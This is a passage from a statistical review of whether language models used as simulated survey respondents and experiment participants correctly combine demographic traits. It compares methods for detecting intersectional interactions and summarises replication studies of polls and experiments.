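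Mistral-7B gave similar results on two survey rounds, with base-model deficits of 7.3 and 3.6 points. For religion, however, the test could reliably detect only changes of 5.3 points or more, which is larger than the deficit. The Mistral results therefore support the conclusion about race better than the one about religion. These findings don't apply directly to the OpenAI and Anthropic models, whose base versions are not public.

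The deficits might be similar before and after tuning only because both versions choose between traits almost at random. Tuning can still change how strongly a model responds to individual traits. Zhou and colleagues studied OLMo-3, an open model whose intermediate versions are public. The first stage of its tuning strengthened the attribute's effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. The study measured the effect of each trait alone in a prompt, so a model could become more responsive to traits in general and still neglect one when given two.

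### Rare combinations

Models might do worst on combinations of traits that are rare in life and in their training text. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured rarity by dividing the share of people who have both traits by the share expected if the traits were unrelated. The ratio was about 0.14 for the rarest combinations, which included Republican atheists and Black Republicans, so these were about one-seventh as common as expected.

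The rarest combinations had the largest raw errors, but they also had the smallest samples, which made their survey figures noisier. For Republican atheists, the distance between simulated and real answers was 0.277. Subtracting 0.099 for expected sampling noise leaves 0.178, slightly below the figure for common combinations. Over all pairs, the corrected error was if anything a little larger for common combinations (a correlation of 0.13).

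This correction probably removes too much. Noise adds less than its full size to an error that is already large, as Rennard and Xypolopoulos acknowledge, and the overcorrection is greatest for small cells. If the squares of the two components add instead, the corrected error for Republican atheists is √(0.277² − 0.099²), or about 0.26. The same calculation gives about 0.23 for the average pair.

In cells with at least 100 respondents, which needed no correction, the correlation between rarity and error was close to zero. Unusual combinations of traits are therefore unlikely to produce much larger errors. Slightly larger errors remain possible, because this check excludes many of the rarest groups, including Black Republicans.

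### Why adding the model's own answers does not help

If a model fails to combine traits, a researcher might ask it about women and older people separately, then add the two simulated tilts. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tried this, and it made the estimates slightly worse. For pairs of traits, the average distance from the real answers rose from 0.238 to 0.247 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.296 to 0.322 for Gemma-2-9B.

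Adding the real single-trait tilts works well, giving a distance of only 0.062, but the model's single-trait answers are already wrong. GPT-4o-mini was off by an average of 0.212 for one trait, 0.238 for two and 0.269 for three, though part of that increase is noise in the smaller survey cells. Adding two wrong answers can combine their errors. In the invented example, the collapsed answer for older women was 12 points from the truth, while the additive answer would have been 22 points away.

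Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore treat collapse and inaccuracy as separate defects, and estimate that collapse currently reduces accuracy very little. On the same questions, GPT-5.5's errors were 34 to 38 per cent smaller than GPT-4o-mini's, but it collapsed about as often. Collapse would reduce accuracy noticeably if single-trait answers were nearly right. A model that described women and older people perfectly, but ignored one trait when asked about older women, would be off by the ignored trait's tilt, typically 4 to 9 points. Adding its two single-trait answers together would remove most of that error.

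## How to tell an interaction from two separate effects in a model's answers

Audits of language models for bias against people with several disadvantaged traits often report that such traits compound, which seems to be the opposite of collapse. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) had four models explain mathematics and science problems to students with different profiles, then measured the reading level of the explanations. The gap between the most privileged and the most marginalised profiles reached 2.55 school grades. They concluded that the effects compound non-additively, because the gap was larger than any single trait predicts. But three traits that each lowered the reading level by 0.85 grades would add up to the same gap without any interaction.

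### Farther than either trait alone

Rahul and colleagues examine the rule behind such conclusions. A combination counts as intersectional under this rule if the model's answers for it differ more from a reference than its answers for either trait alone. The reference is usually the average of all profiles or the most privileged profile.

Suppose a model rates people's anxiety and depression, and the reference is a Hindu man. Changing "man" to "woman" adds 3 points of anxiety, and changing "Hindu" to "Muslim" adds 4 points of depression. If the two effects add up, a Muslim woman scores 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 higher on depression. Her distance from the reference is √(3² + 4²) = 5, which is more than either change produces alone. Under the rule, this counts as an intersectional effect even though there is no interaction.

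This happens under a wide range of conditions. Let u and v be the two traits' shifts, each a list of changes in everything the model rates, with u at least as long as v. Under pure addition the combination shifts by u + v, and

|u + v|² − |u|² = |v|² + 2 u·v,

where |u| is the length of a shift and u·v is |u| × |v| × the cosine of the angle between the shifts. The combination is therefore farther from the reference than either trait whenever

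u·v > −½|v|².

If the two shifts are equally long, this is true at any angle below 120 degrees. If one is half as long as the other, the limit is about 104 degrees. When two traits have unrelated effects, their shifts are about 90 degrees apart, so they satisfy the rule by addition alone, without any interaction.

The rule can also miss real interactions. Suppose that in a model's answers, one trait raises anxiety by 3 points and another lowers it by 3. Adding the two effects predicts no change for people with both traits, but the model's answers put their anxiety 2 points above the reference. The rule does not flag this 2-point interaction, because the combination is still closer to the reference than either trait alone.

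*Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models* (2021), an older audit, had a similar problem but reached the opposite conclusion. It compared the average sentiment of models' text about people with several traits and people with one. Only 19 combinations of three traits scored lower than each of their traits alone, and the paper concluded that single traits largely predict intersectional bias. But if every trait lowers the score, adding their effects gives a prediction below the score for any one trait. A combination that scores no lower than its single traits may therefore differ from the additive prediction too, unless the differences are too small to measure. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) pairs single-trait test items with multi-trait versions to see whether conclusions about fairness change. According to Rahul and colleagues, it has no additive prediction either.

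A significance test does not fix the rule if it only checks whether identity has any effect. One such test shuffles the identity labels among the personas and checks how often chance alone produces an excess distance as large as the observed one. Shuffling removes the effects of single traits along with any interactions, so two ordinary biases that add up will easily pass the test even without an interaction.

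### Distance from the additive prediction

Rahul and colleagues propose a replacement called the Additive Intersectional Screen. It starts with a regression on all six traits in their personas:

predicted answers = c + β(gender) + β(age) + β(orientation) + β(class) + β(religion) + β(caste).

A persona's residual is the difference between the model's answers and this prediction. The regression has no terms for combinations of traits, so any interaction remains in the residuals. The screen averages the residuals of all the personas in a cell, and the length of that average is the cell's distance from additivity. For the Muslim woman in the example, this distance would be zero. The regression uses all six traits because, if it used only the cell's own two and the cell happened to contain many poor personas, the effect of poverty could look like an interaction.

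By chance, every cell departs somewhat from additivity, and small cells depart more. To measure how much, the researchers create 2,000 artificial datasets without interactions. In each one, they add each persona's residual to its predicted answers after randomly keeping or flipping the residual's sign. Suppose an interaction raises anxiety by 1 point for everyone in a cell. After the flips, about half of the personas are 1 point above their predictions and the rest are 1 point below, so the average difference is close to zero. The effects of single traits remain because they are part of the predictions.

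The audit covers 738 cells. Testing each at the usual 5 per cent level would produce about 37 false alarms if there were no interactions, so the screen uses a stricter threshold. It converts each distance to a z-score, which makes large and small cells comparable, and records the largest of the 738 z-scores in each artificial dataset. A cell in the real data counts as an interaction only if its z-score exceeds 95 per cent of those maxima. The chance of any false alarm is then about 5 per cent, provided the residuals are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

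### A benchmark with planted interactions

No one can tell from real answers which flags are correct, so Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets from three models' answers, keeping the effects of single traits but removing all interactions. They then planted interactions by shifting the answers in certain cells by one standard deviation of the residuals.

| Measure | How the null datasets were made | False cells per dataset | Planted interactions found (%) | Flags that were correct (%) |
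|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farther than either trait | Labels shuffled | 66.1 | 48 | 6 |
| Farther than either trait | Residual signs flipped | 0.03 | 32 | 99 |
| Distance from additive prediction | Residual signs flipped | 0.09 | 84 | 99 |

In every dataset, the old rule reported false interactions when the labels were shuffled. Flipping residual signs stopped these false alarms, but the rule then found only 32 per cent of the planted interactions, compared with 84 per cent for the new measure. How often the old rule finds an interaction depends on the interaction's direction. When the researchers planted an interaction of 0.8 standard deviations in the same direction as the cell's existing shift, the old rule found it 93 per cent of the time and the new measure 90 per cent. When they planted it at a right angle to that shift, the old rule found it 35 per cent of the time and the new measure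 97 per cent.

The figure of 84 per cent probably overstates the new screen's performance because, as Rahul and colleagues acknowledge, the planted pattern copied interactions that the screen had already found in real answers. The screen found only 53 per cent of interactions that affected a single questionnaire item. A regression that tests every item separately found 97 per cent of these, but nearly half of its flags were false.

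With suitable standard errors, the item-by-item regression also found 76 per cent of the copied pattern, and it raised false alarms in about as few datasets as the screen. Both methods compare cells with an additive prediction, and that comparison seems to account for more of the improvement than the choice of distance measure.

### Rounded answers

The answers in that benchmark were continuous, but people and models fill in questionnaires with whole numbers. Suppose a persona's underlying score is 2.2, each of two traits adds 0.2, and the answer is the score rounded to the nearest whole number. The answer is 2 with neither trait, 2 with either one alone (a score of 2.4), and 3 with both (a score of 2.6). The underlying scores are additive, but the difference of differences in the answers is 3 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 1.

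The new screen raised false alarms in 20 per cent of datasets with rounded answers, even when Rahul and colleagues ignored flags in the few cells that rounding had moved away from additivity. Counting those flags raises the figure to 40 per cent. The researchers report both figures because their preregistered plan treated every flag in such data as false. The other published methods they tried, including MAIHDA, raised false alarms in 73 to 100 per cent of datasets.

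A further check showed that rounding caused the extra flags. When the researchers kept the rounded noise but made the expected answers exactly additive, the screen's false-alarm rate fell to between 3.0 and 6.5 per cent. The extra flags therefore mark real interactions on the answer scale, even though the underlying scores have none. Rounding also makes planted interactions harder to find, and the screen detected only 29 per cent of those that were one standard deviation in size.

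Some auditing rules are especially sensitive to this effect. *HInter* (2025) describes a testing tool that reports hidden bias when replacing two identity words together changes a model's answer but replacing either word alone does not. The rounding example meets this condition. When Rahul and colleagues applied the rule to simulated additive data, it flagged nearly every item. Such a tool can still help developers find inputs that cause failures, but its flags are poor evidence of interactions.

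Simulated opinion surveys can have a milder form of the same problem. Rennard and Xypolopoulos report that models tended to assign their 1,000 hypothetical respondents in multiples of 25 or 50. If a model rounds to the nearest 2.5 per cent, a shift from 50 to 51 per cent disappears, but two such shifts together make 52, which rounds to 52.5. Rennard and Xypolopoulos treat this rounding as part of the run-to-run noise in their reference points.

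### Ten thousand Indian personas

Rahul and colleagues applied the screen to 10,000 synthetic Indian personas. They assigned the six traits independently, except that they chose each persona's religion from those in which its caste occurs. Assigning traits this way makes their effects easier to separate, although the traits are not so independent in real populations. Each persona appeared in a short everyday scene, such as a queue at a public office, and the models rated the persona on 82 questionnaire items about personality, empathy, anxiety and depression.

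Across 13 open models, the screen flagged an average of 22 cells (3.0 per cent) when the researchers combined the items into nine trait scores, and 7.5 per cent when they kept the items separate. The old rule with shuffled labels flagged 52 cells on the trait scores, only about nine of which were among the screen's 22.

In every model, the largest group of interactions was between gender identity and sexual orientation. Their 12 combinations make up less than 2 per cent of the tested cells but received a third of the flags. Queer transgender people and heterosexual transgender people were flagged in all 13 models, and queer men in 12. The models typically rated queer transgender personas as more extraverted and less anxious than the separate effects of the two labels would suggest. The difference in anxiety was small, at 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 21.

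The groups that showed these interactions varied less than the interactions' direction. With the original wording, 7 of the 12 models that also received reworded prompts gave queer transgender personas less anxiety than predicted. Only 5 did with one new wording, and 1 with the other. When the researchers tested five models on a new sample of personas, about half of all flagged cells were significant again, and the three main cells were significant again in nearly every case.

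The main sample was too small to show much about caste and class. Of the caste and class combinations, 47 had fewer than 50 personas, so the researchers excluded them. They instead used counterfactual prompts, which vary two labels in a persona and keep everything else the same. Each persona had four versions: the original, one with "Brahmin" (a high-ranking caste) changed to "Dalit" (a group historically treated as untouchable), one with "rich" changed to "poor working class", and one with both changes.

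In 12 of the 13 models, the interaction was larger than in a comparison with two minor changes, one to age and one to class. The models typically portrayed poor Dalits as more conscientious and less extraverted than the separate effects of the two labels would suggest, while the effects on anxiety and depression differed between models. Because everything else in the prompt was the same, the two labels must have caused the interaction.

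The study has no answers from real people, so it cannot show whether any of these interactions are correct. Queer transgender Indians' answers may depart from the additive prediction in the same way, in another way or not at all. A model's answers for a cell can also be additive and still be inaccurate. Rahul and colleagues suggest giving the same questionnaires to people.

### Can a model that ignores traits look additive?

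These results seem to conflict with the finding that models usually answer as if they had received only one of two traits. A model that ignores one trait is not adding the two effects. Suppose "transgender" and "queer" each add 2 points of anxiety on their own, but a model adds only 2 points for a person with both labels. The difference of differences is then 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2, the same size as the missing shift. If this happened in most pairs, the screen should have found far more interactions.

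Differences between the models tested are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 8B was in both studies and had a collapse index of 0.95 for two traits. In the Indian audit, no open model had more than 41 flagged cells on trait scores, or 106 on individual items. Nobody has run both tests on the same prompts and questions, so how their results fit together can only be inferred from the study designs.

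The most important difference is probably how each study measured a trait's own effect. Rennard and Xypolopoulos used prompts that contained only that trait, while Rahul and colleagues used personas with six traits and averaged over the other five. Suppose the word "Muslim" shifts an answer by 8 points when it is the only trait, but by 1 point in any longer profile. A comparison with the single-trait prompt shows a 7-point shortfall. A regression on six-trait personas gives "Muslim" an effect of 1 point and shows no interaction, because the shift is 1 point in every cell. If a model ignores a trait in every long profile, the regression gives that trait an effect of zero.

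Zhou and colleagues found that traits have much weaker effects in long profiles, but they measured this in models without instruction tuning, whereas the models in the Indian audit were instruction-tuned.

Averaging can also hide collapse when a model uses different traits for different personas. Suppose it uses only one of the six traits for each persona, chosen at random. Each trait then determines a sixth of the answers, so a cell's average contains a sixth of each trait's shift. That average is additive, although no single answer combines two traits. An interaction appears only if the choice depends on the traits' values, for example if "transgender" overrides sexual orientation but "man" does not.

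The flagged combinations of gender and orientation could be cases of this kind. In the example with 2 points of anxiety for each label, the collapsed answers and the additive predictions would be:

| | Collapsed answer | Additive prediction from the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Heterosexual man | 0 | 0.5 |
| Queer man | 2 | 1.5 |
| Heterosexual transgender person | 2 | 1.5 |
| Queer transgender person | 2 | 2.5 |

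Queer transgender people are below their prediction, while queer men and heterosexual transgender people are above theirs. The audit found the same pattern for anxiety under its main wording. This is weak evidence, because any interaction that lowers one cell of a two-by-two table relative to its prediction also raises the neighbouring cells relative to theirs. Rahul and colleagues found a similar dependence in the real table, which has three genders and four orientations. After they allowed for the interaction in queer transgender personas, the result for queer men remained significant in only 4 of the 12 models where it had been significant before.

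The screen's limited statistical power also makes the conflict look larger than it is. In the benchmark with continuous trait scores and five randomly chosen cells, the screen detected 95 per cent of interactions of 1 standard deviation, 52 per cent of those of 0.5 and 2 per cent of those of 0.2, so an unflagged cell may still contain a modest interaction. The collapse index pools hundreds of thousands of comparisons and can detect a tendency too weak to find in any one cell. The index also doesn't depend on the size of the errors, whereas the screen is more likely to flag large departures.

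Power was especially low for caste. Of the 738 tested cells, 511 include a caste, and these typically contain 50 to 110 personas, compared with about 830 for each combination of gender and orientation. Only about one flagged cell per model includes a caste. Most of the other 227 cells passed, but the screen flagged about 9 per cent of them on trait scores and 22 per cent on separate items. The overall figure of 3.0 per cent therefore understates how often the models depart from addition in cells where the test had a reasonable chance of detecting it.

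A model might also combine traits differently when rating one person's character than when estimating how a group's opinions divide. The Indian personas had no race or party, two traits that are prominent in the American results. In all 13 open models, the scene with the largest effect shifted the separate items more than any identity label did. In five models that the researchers studied more closely, the labels explained only 10 to 28 per cent of the variation in the items.

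Giving a model the same questionnaires with one, two and six traits in the prompt would test these explanations. Rahul and colleagues included 1,000 personas with no identity traits, but none with only one. Both studies could be right if traits have large effects on a model's answers when given alone, and much smaller, additive effects in full profiles.

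## Whether simulated respondents reproduce interactions found in people

To check whether a model's interactions are right, researchers have to ask the same questions of real people from the same groups, and enough of them to detect an interaction. The Indian audit could not make this check. In surveys the interaction is between two traits, while in experiments it is usually between a treatment and another factor, such as the participant's politics or a second treatment.

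### Gender, race and climate opinion

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, compared answers from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and four smaller open models with those of 978 people who took a national US survey in December 2024. For each respondent, the prompt gave age, race, gender, education, income, ideology, party, region and whether the person was religious. The model picked one answer to each of 20 questions. The researchers put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher values mean more concern about climate change or more support for action. Below, one point means 0.01 on this scale.

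In the survey, women scored 4.3 points higher than men who were similar in other respects. In the models' answers the difference was only 2.1 points, and all six models understated it. The size and direction of this error varied by race:

| Group | Respondents | Error in the gender difference (points) | Standard error | Implied difference in the survey, women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 648 | −3.0 | 0.9 | +5.1 |
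| Black | 105 | +4.2 | 2.1 | −2.1 |
| Hispanic | 135 | −3.7 | 2.1 | +5.8 |
| Other | 90 | −2.5 | 2.2 | +4.6 |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the models' own gender difference is 2.1 points in every group. It agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that the models rated women as more concerned than men among white, Hispanic and Black Americans, while Black women in the sample reported slightly less concern than Black men.

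The models therefore seem to have added roughly the same shift for women of every race. Rahul and colleagues found something similar with six-trait personas, where most combinations of traits looked additive. A regression with only main effects would make the same mistake, but if it were fitted to this survey, it would get the average gender difference right, whereas the models halved it.

The evidence that the models missed an interaction is stronger than the evidence that the gender gap reverses among Black Americans. The models' error for women relative to men is 7.3 points higher among Black respondents than among white respondents, with a standard error of 2.3, which puts it 3.2 standard errors from zero. The reversal depends on a difference of about 2 points among 105 people. Kim and colleagues tested the models' errors and not this human difference, but its standard error must also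 be about 2 points, so the survey is compatible with Black women being as concerned as Black men, or slightly more concerned.

The interaction itself could also be due to chance. The regression that produced it included 33 terms for combinations of race with another trait, and the researchers neither preregistered the analysis nor corrected for multiple tests. A strict correction for 33 tests would require a result about 3.2 standard errors from zero, which this one only just reaches. But Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which gender, party and education predicted support for climate policy differently across racial groups, which makes a chance result less likely.

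### What happens when gender is the only trait

Kim and colleagues also gave the models shorter profiles. When the prompt mentioned only gender, the models overstated women's concern relative to men's by 0.135 on the scale used for this check. When it mentioned gender and income, they understated it by 0.143. With three to seven traits, they understated it by between 0.117 and 0.135.

The paper attributes the change of sign to the interaction with race, which a model cannot take into account if the prompt does not mention race. But the profile with gender and income did not mention race either, so this cannot be the main reason. A simpler explanation is that gender influences the answers strongly when it is the only trait in the prompt, and much less once the prompt includes another. This would help reconcile the collapse found in two-trait prompts with the near-additive answers to long profiles.

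It is harder to say how much the influence weakens, because the check seems to use different units from the main analysis. For the same full profiles, the gender error is −0.117 in the check and −0.021 in the main analysis, and the race error is 0.148 and 0.030, roughly a fivefold difference. On the main scale, the error with gender alone would be about +3 points. Women actually scored about 4 points higher than men, so the gender difference in the models' answers would be about 7 points when gender is the only trait and 2 points in the full profile.

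### Lost variance

The models' answers had 28 per cent less variance than people's, averaged over the 20 questions. This figure pools the answers of all six models, so it counts disagreement between models as variation among respondents. On one question about media coverage, GPT-4o gave the same answer for every persona, but the pooled variance was 90 per cent of the human variance because the other models answered differently. The average variance of the individual models, calculated from the standard deviations in the paper, was about 43 per cent lower than people's.

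Some loss of variance is inevitable with this method, because five of the models always gave their most probable answer. Their answers could differ only where profiles differed, whereas two people with the same profile often disagree. Differences between groups can still be too large when individuals vary too little. The models gave very conservative people scores 25 points below those of moderates, compared with 18 points in the survey, but they understated the effect of gender.

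### Three traits and five people

The most striking errors Kim and colleagues report are for combinations of race, gender and ideology. Among very conservative Black respondents, the models' estimates were 19 points too low for men and 5 points too high for women. Among very conservative Hispanic respondents, they were 10 points too high for men and 14 points too low for women. Kim and colleagues conclude that errors compound when the three traits are combined.

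These results depend on very few people. The sample had 89 very conservative respondents, or 9 per cent. If the share was the same among the 105 Black respondents and among Hispanic respondents, about ten of the 89 were Black, or five of each sex, and about twelve were Hispanic. The paper does not give the counts, but its standard errors are about what groups of five or six people would produce. In a group of five, one person whose answers averaged 50 points lower would lower the group's average by 10 points.

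Kim and colleagues estimated how much the gender error among very conservative people differed from the gender error among moderates. The difference was +19.8 points for Black respondents (standard error 8.2) and −22.7 for Hispanic respondents (standard error 7.6), or 2.4 and 3.0 standard errors from zero. But the four regressions, one for each racial group, contained 16 such terms. A strict correction for that many tests would require almost 3.0 standard errors, and more in cells this small, where the usual formula understates uncertainty. There was also no obvious reason to expect opposite signs in the two groups, and Kim and colleagues call all their analyses exploratory. The three-way results are worth testing in a larger survey, but they are weak evidence that models misjudge these groups.

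### Polls that compare groups one trait at a time

The survey company Verasight has published several comparisons between its own polls and simulated versions of them. In the first, *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) gave OpenAI models the traits of 1,500 American adults, including ideology and party, and asked how each person would answer. The national percentages were off by an average of 4 points for the best model, GPT-4o-mini, and 23 points for the worst.

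Errors were larger within groups. In GPT-4o-mini's simulation, 85 per cent of Black respondents disapproved of Donald Trump, compared with 70 per cent in the poll. Among people of "other" race, disapproval was 40 per cent in the simulation and 60 per cent in the poll. Morris gives an average error of 8 points for racial and age groups. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) give the average error from the same work as 10 points, with errors of up to 30 points in the smallest groups.

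Part of this error is sampling noise in the real poll. On a question with five equally popular options, chance moves each percentage by an average of about 3 points in a group of 100 people and 6 points in a group of 30. If the squares of the sampling error and the simulation error add, removing 3 points of noise from an average error of 10 leaves 9.5, so noise explains little of the average. It matters more for the 30-point error, because the largest of many errors is likely to come from a small group whose sample was also unrepresentative. The 15-point error for Black respondents is too large to be mostly noise, since the standard error would be about 3 points if they made up an eighth of the sample.

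Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it gains if simulated ones look bad. Its method may also have affected the results, because the model gave a single answer for each persona, and in other tests this did worse than asking for a distribution of answers. But the reports also include results favourable to the models. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025), the best configuration tried had an error of less than one point on voting intentions for Congress.

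The figure of 4 points applies only to familiar political questions. When Morris and Leff put 52 questions submitted by other researchers to GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, the average error in the national percentages was 14.5 points (12.1 for politics and 23.4 for health care). Morris and colleagues had already tried GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning and records of whether each person had voted, and neither reliably reduced the errors.

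None of these polls tests interactions, because the published results group respondents by only one trait at a time. The error for Black respondents could come from a wrong main effect of race or mainly from Black Republicans. Verasight has the individual answers needed to distinguish these explanations, but a poll of 1,500 would again include few Black Republicans.

### Accuracy in Chile

Abeliuk, Gaete and Bro (2025), in *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys*, looked for interactions in the accuracy of models' predictions. They asked models to predict how individual Chileans had voted in a presidential election and a constitutional referendum, and what they thought about abortion. They used a regression to test which traits made a correct prediction more likely.

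With Llama-13B, the study's best model overall, religious women were harder to predict than the separate effects of gender and religion would suggest. The interaction lowered the log-odds of a correct prediction by 0.52. If the model's accuracy were 65 per cent for non-religious men, the estimates imply it would be 67 per cent for non-religious women, 66 per cent for religious men and 56 per cent for religious women. Education and ideology also interacted. Compared with having no political identity, being on the left raised the log-odds of a correct prediction by 1.9 among the most educated people and by 0.5 among the least educated.

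An audit of one trait at a time would have attributed part of the difficulty to all women and all religious people. But the regression cannot show which way the model's answers were wrong, or whether the model was at fault. If religious women are more evenly divided on these questions, any method will predict their answers less well. Abeliuk and colleagues allow for such differences when comparing single groups, by dividing the model's accuracy by that of a random forest fitted to the same people, but they make no such adjustment in the regression. They also show only regressions with at least one significant interaction, so the reader cannot tell how many they tried.

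### Replicating published experiments

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to conditions and compare their answers. The main effect is the treatment's average effect. There is an interaction when the effect depends on another factor, such as who receives the treatment. For example, plain packaging might make a food seem purer only to people who already care about ingredients. Many published experiments report both main effects and interactions, so researchers can rerun them with simulated participants and count how often each reappears.

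In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication*, Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test on 45 experiments from 14 papers published in the *Journal of Marketing* in 2023 and early 2024. For each experiment, they created as many personas as there had been participants, with the same mix of traits, for a total of 19,447. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, took on each persona, viewed the original text, images or video, and answered the original questions. They counted a result as reproduced if the simulated result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original, or if neither was significant.

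The personas reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76 per cent) but only 6 of 22 interactions (27 per cent). The numbers are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The 95 per cent interval is about 67 to 83 per cent for main effects and 13 to 48 per cent for interactions. Both intervals are somewhat too narrow, because several results often came from the same experiment. The lead author works for the company Viewpoints AI, and the study presents personas as a promising research tool, so any commercial interest probably favours personas, unlike Verasight's.

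A larger replication project by Cui and colleagues found a smaller gap between main effects and interactions. According to Hoq and Weninger's *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of main effects and 46 to 63 per cent of interactions across dozens of psychological experiments. The gap is between 10 and 35 points, depending on which ends of the ranges one compares, compared with 49 points in the marketing experiments. The project's experiments describe scenarios from psychology and management, according to *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), which reuses the data.

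Accounts of the Cui project disagree about the size of the simulated effects. Yeykelis and colleagues, citing a 2024 version, say the effects were smaller than the originals. Hoq and Weninger say they were often larger, and that the model produced significant results where the original studies had found none. The size of the effects affects the replication rates, because exaggerated effects reach significance more easily.

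### Are the published interactions real?

Yeykelis and colleagues argue that a low replication rate for interactions may be due to problems with the original experiments rather than with the model. They say that interactions also replicate less often than main effects when the new participants are people, because interactions need more statistical power and depend more on context.

Even a perfect simulation can be expected to reproduce only a small share of published interactions. Suppose researchers test 100 interactions, of which 50 are real and have a 10 per cent chance of detection, as in Gelman's example. They will find about 5 of the real ones, and about 2.5 of the other 50 will be significant by chance. If journals publish only significant results, a third of the published interactions will be false. A perfect simulation with the same number of respondents would reproduce about 10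 per cent of the real published interactions and, in the same direction, 2.5 per cent of the false ones, or 7.5 per cent overall.

Low statistical power is less of a problem with personas than with people. If simulated answers vary less, as they did in the climate study, the same number of personas can detect a smaller effect. A model that combined the factors correctly should then reproduce more of the real interactions than a human replication would. But less noise does not help when the original finding was false or exaggerated, and a good simulation should fail to reproduce a false one.

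Yeykelis and colleagues also group the results of the marketing experiments by the strength of the original evidence, using the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect. Personas reproduced 54 of 65 findings with p-values below 0.001 (83 per cent), but only 21 of 37 with values between 0.001 and 0.05 (57 per cent). If the published interactions had weaker evidence than the main effects, as seems likely, that would explain part of their lower rate. It probably does not explain all of it, since 57 per cent is still about twice the 27 per cent for interactions.

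In 24 of the findings, the original effect was not significant, with a p-value above 0.1. The personas reproduced 10 of these null results, but in the other 14 the simulation produced a significant effect. An interaction can therefore count as a failure either because the model missed it or because the model produced one that the original experiment had not found, and the rate of 27 per cent combines both errors.

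These replication rates are reasons to distrust simulated interactions, but they don't measure how badly models combine factors. A better test would measure the same 22 interactions in new human samples, much larger than the originals, and compare the personas' results with those.

### Treatments that affect some groups more than others

Hoq and Weninger avoided the problem of unreliable published results by analysing the individual answers from one experiment. In it, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and about half of them also saw a credibility label generated by an AI system. Hoq and Weninger then had three models give ratings for the same people and headlines, and measured how much of the variance in ratings each effect accounted for:

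| | Effect of the label (%) | Interaction of label and political affiliation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2 | negligible |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 16.8 | 1.1 |

GPT-5.2 came closest to the label's average effect but showed almost none of the small interaction. The two smaller models showed interactions four to five times as large as people's. Their figures may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers set the models to give the same rating every time, and an interaction makes up a larger percentage of the variance when there is less random variation. The percentages also don't show the direction of an interaction, so a model could match the human figure of 0.2 per cent even if it made liberals more responsive to the label, when in the human data conservatives were more responsive.

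Hoq and Weninger also calculated how much the label changed the average rating for 63 combinations of headline, political affiliation and label. GPT-5.2's changes had a correlation of 0.86 with people's. This is a good result, but the labels ranged from "Inaccurate" to "Accurate", so a model could achieve a high correlation by raising or lowering ratings to match the label, even if it treated liberals and conservatives alike and so missed the interaction.

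Simulations exaggerate treatment effects less when the model has richer information about each person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and had them complete surveys and five experiments. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 simulates each person. The simulations exaggerated the treatment effects when the prompt contained only demographic traits. Adding the interview and survey answers removed 46 per cent of the exaggeration (95 per cent interval, 27 to 73 per cent).

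A simulation that exaggerates treatment effects also exaggerates the differences in effect between groups. If a message raises support by 2 percentage points among men and 4 among women, a simulation that doubles both effects will show a difference of 4 points instead of 2. The interaction is then wrong when measured in percentage points, even though the ratio of the two effects is correct.

A sample of about 1,000 people can reveal only large differences in a treatment's effect between groups. If half of the 1,052 participants receive a treatment, the standard error of its average effect is 0.06 standard deviations of the answers. The standard error of the difference in effect between two equal groups is 0.12, so the true difference must be about 0.35 to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected. If one group is an eighth of the sample, the true difference must be about 0.5, which is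 larger than the whole effect of most messages. When a study compares 30 such differences in people, one or two can be expected to be significant by chance.

Simulated participants can produce many more significant differences than the same number of people, because their answers vary less and their treatment effects are larger. Counting significant differences is therefore a poor way to compare simulations with people. A difference found only in the simulation might not exist in people, or it might be real but too small for the human sample to detect. Comparing the sizes of the differences, with their uncertainty, would distinguish these cases better, but only with a larger human sample.

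In *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, Li and Ji (2026) simulated all 59,508 participants in a 62-country experiment, which tested 11 messages or exercises meant to change climate attitudes and behaviour. They used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which were small and inexpensive even when new. The models described beliefs and support for policies fairly well, with an average error for a country of less than 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and often much less. But their estimates of how much each treatment changed people's answers were off by about 9 points on average, compared with 4.3 for an ordinary regression, which had the advantage of learning from the participants' own answers.

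The simulations did not reliably predict treatment effects better in the countries they described better. For GPT-4o-mini, the correlation between the two kinds of error was between 0.11 and 0.22, depending on the outcome. The lists of the ten countries with the smallest error of each kind had three countries in common, and the lists of the ten with the largest had one. Two lists of ten chosen at random would share 1.6 countries on average.

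Noise may explain some of this mismatch. Although the whole sample was very large, each country had only about 80 people per condition. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the estimated effect of one treatment in one country has a standard error of about 4 points.

The error also depended on the treatment. GPT-4o-mini overestimated effects on climate beliefs by 10 points on average for exercises that asked people to imagine a situation, such as their own future, but by only about 3 points for messages about what other people think and do. A researcher therefore cannot correct the simulations by shrinking every effect by the same amount. Asking the model to reason step by step from a theory of values, beliefs and norms reduced the average error in treatment effects by 34 to 43 per cent. However, the prompts that best predicted individual answers did not best predict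 the treatments' effects, so Li and Ji could not have chosen the better prompt for estimating effects by checking the simulations against an ordinary survey.

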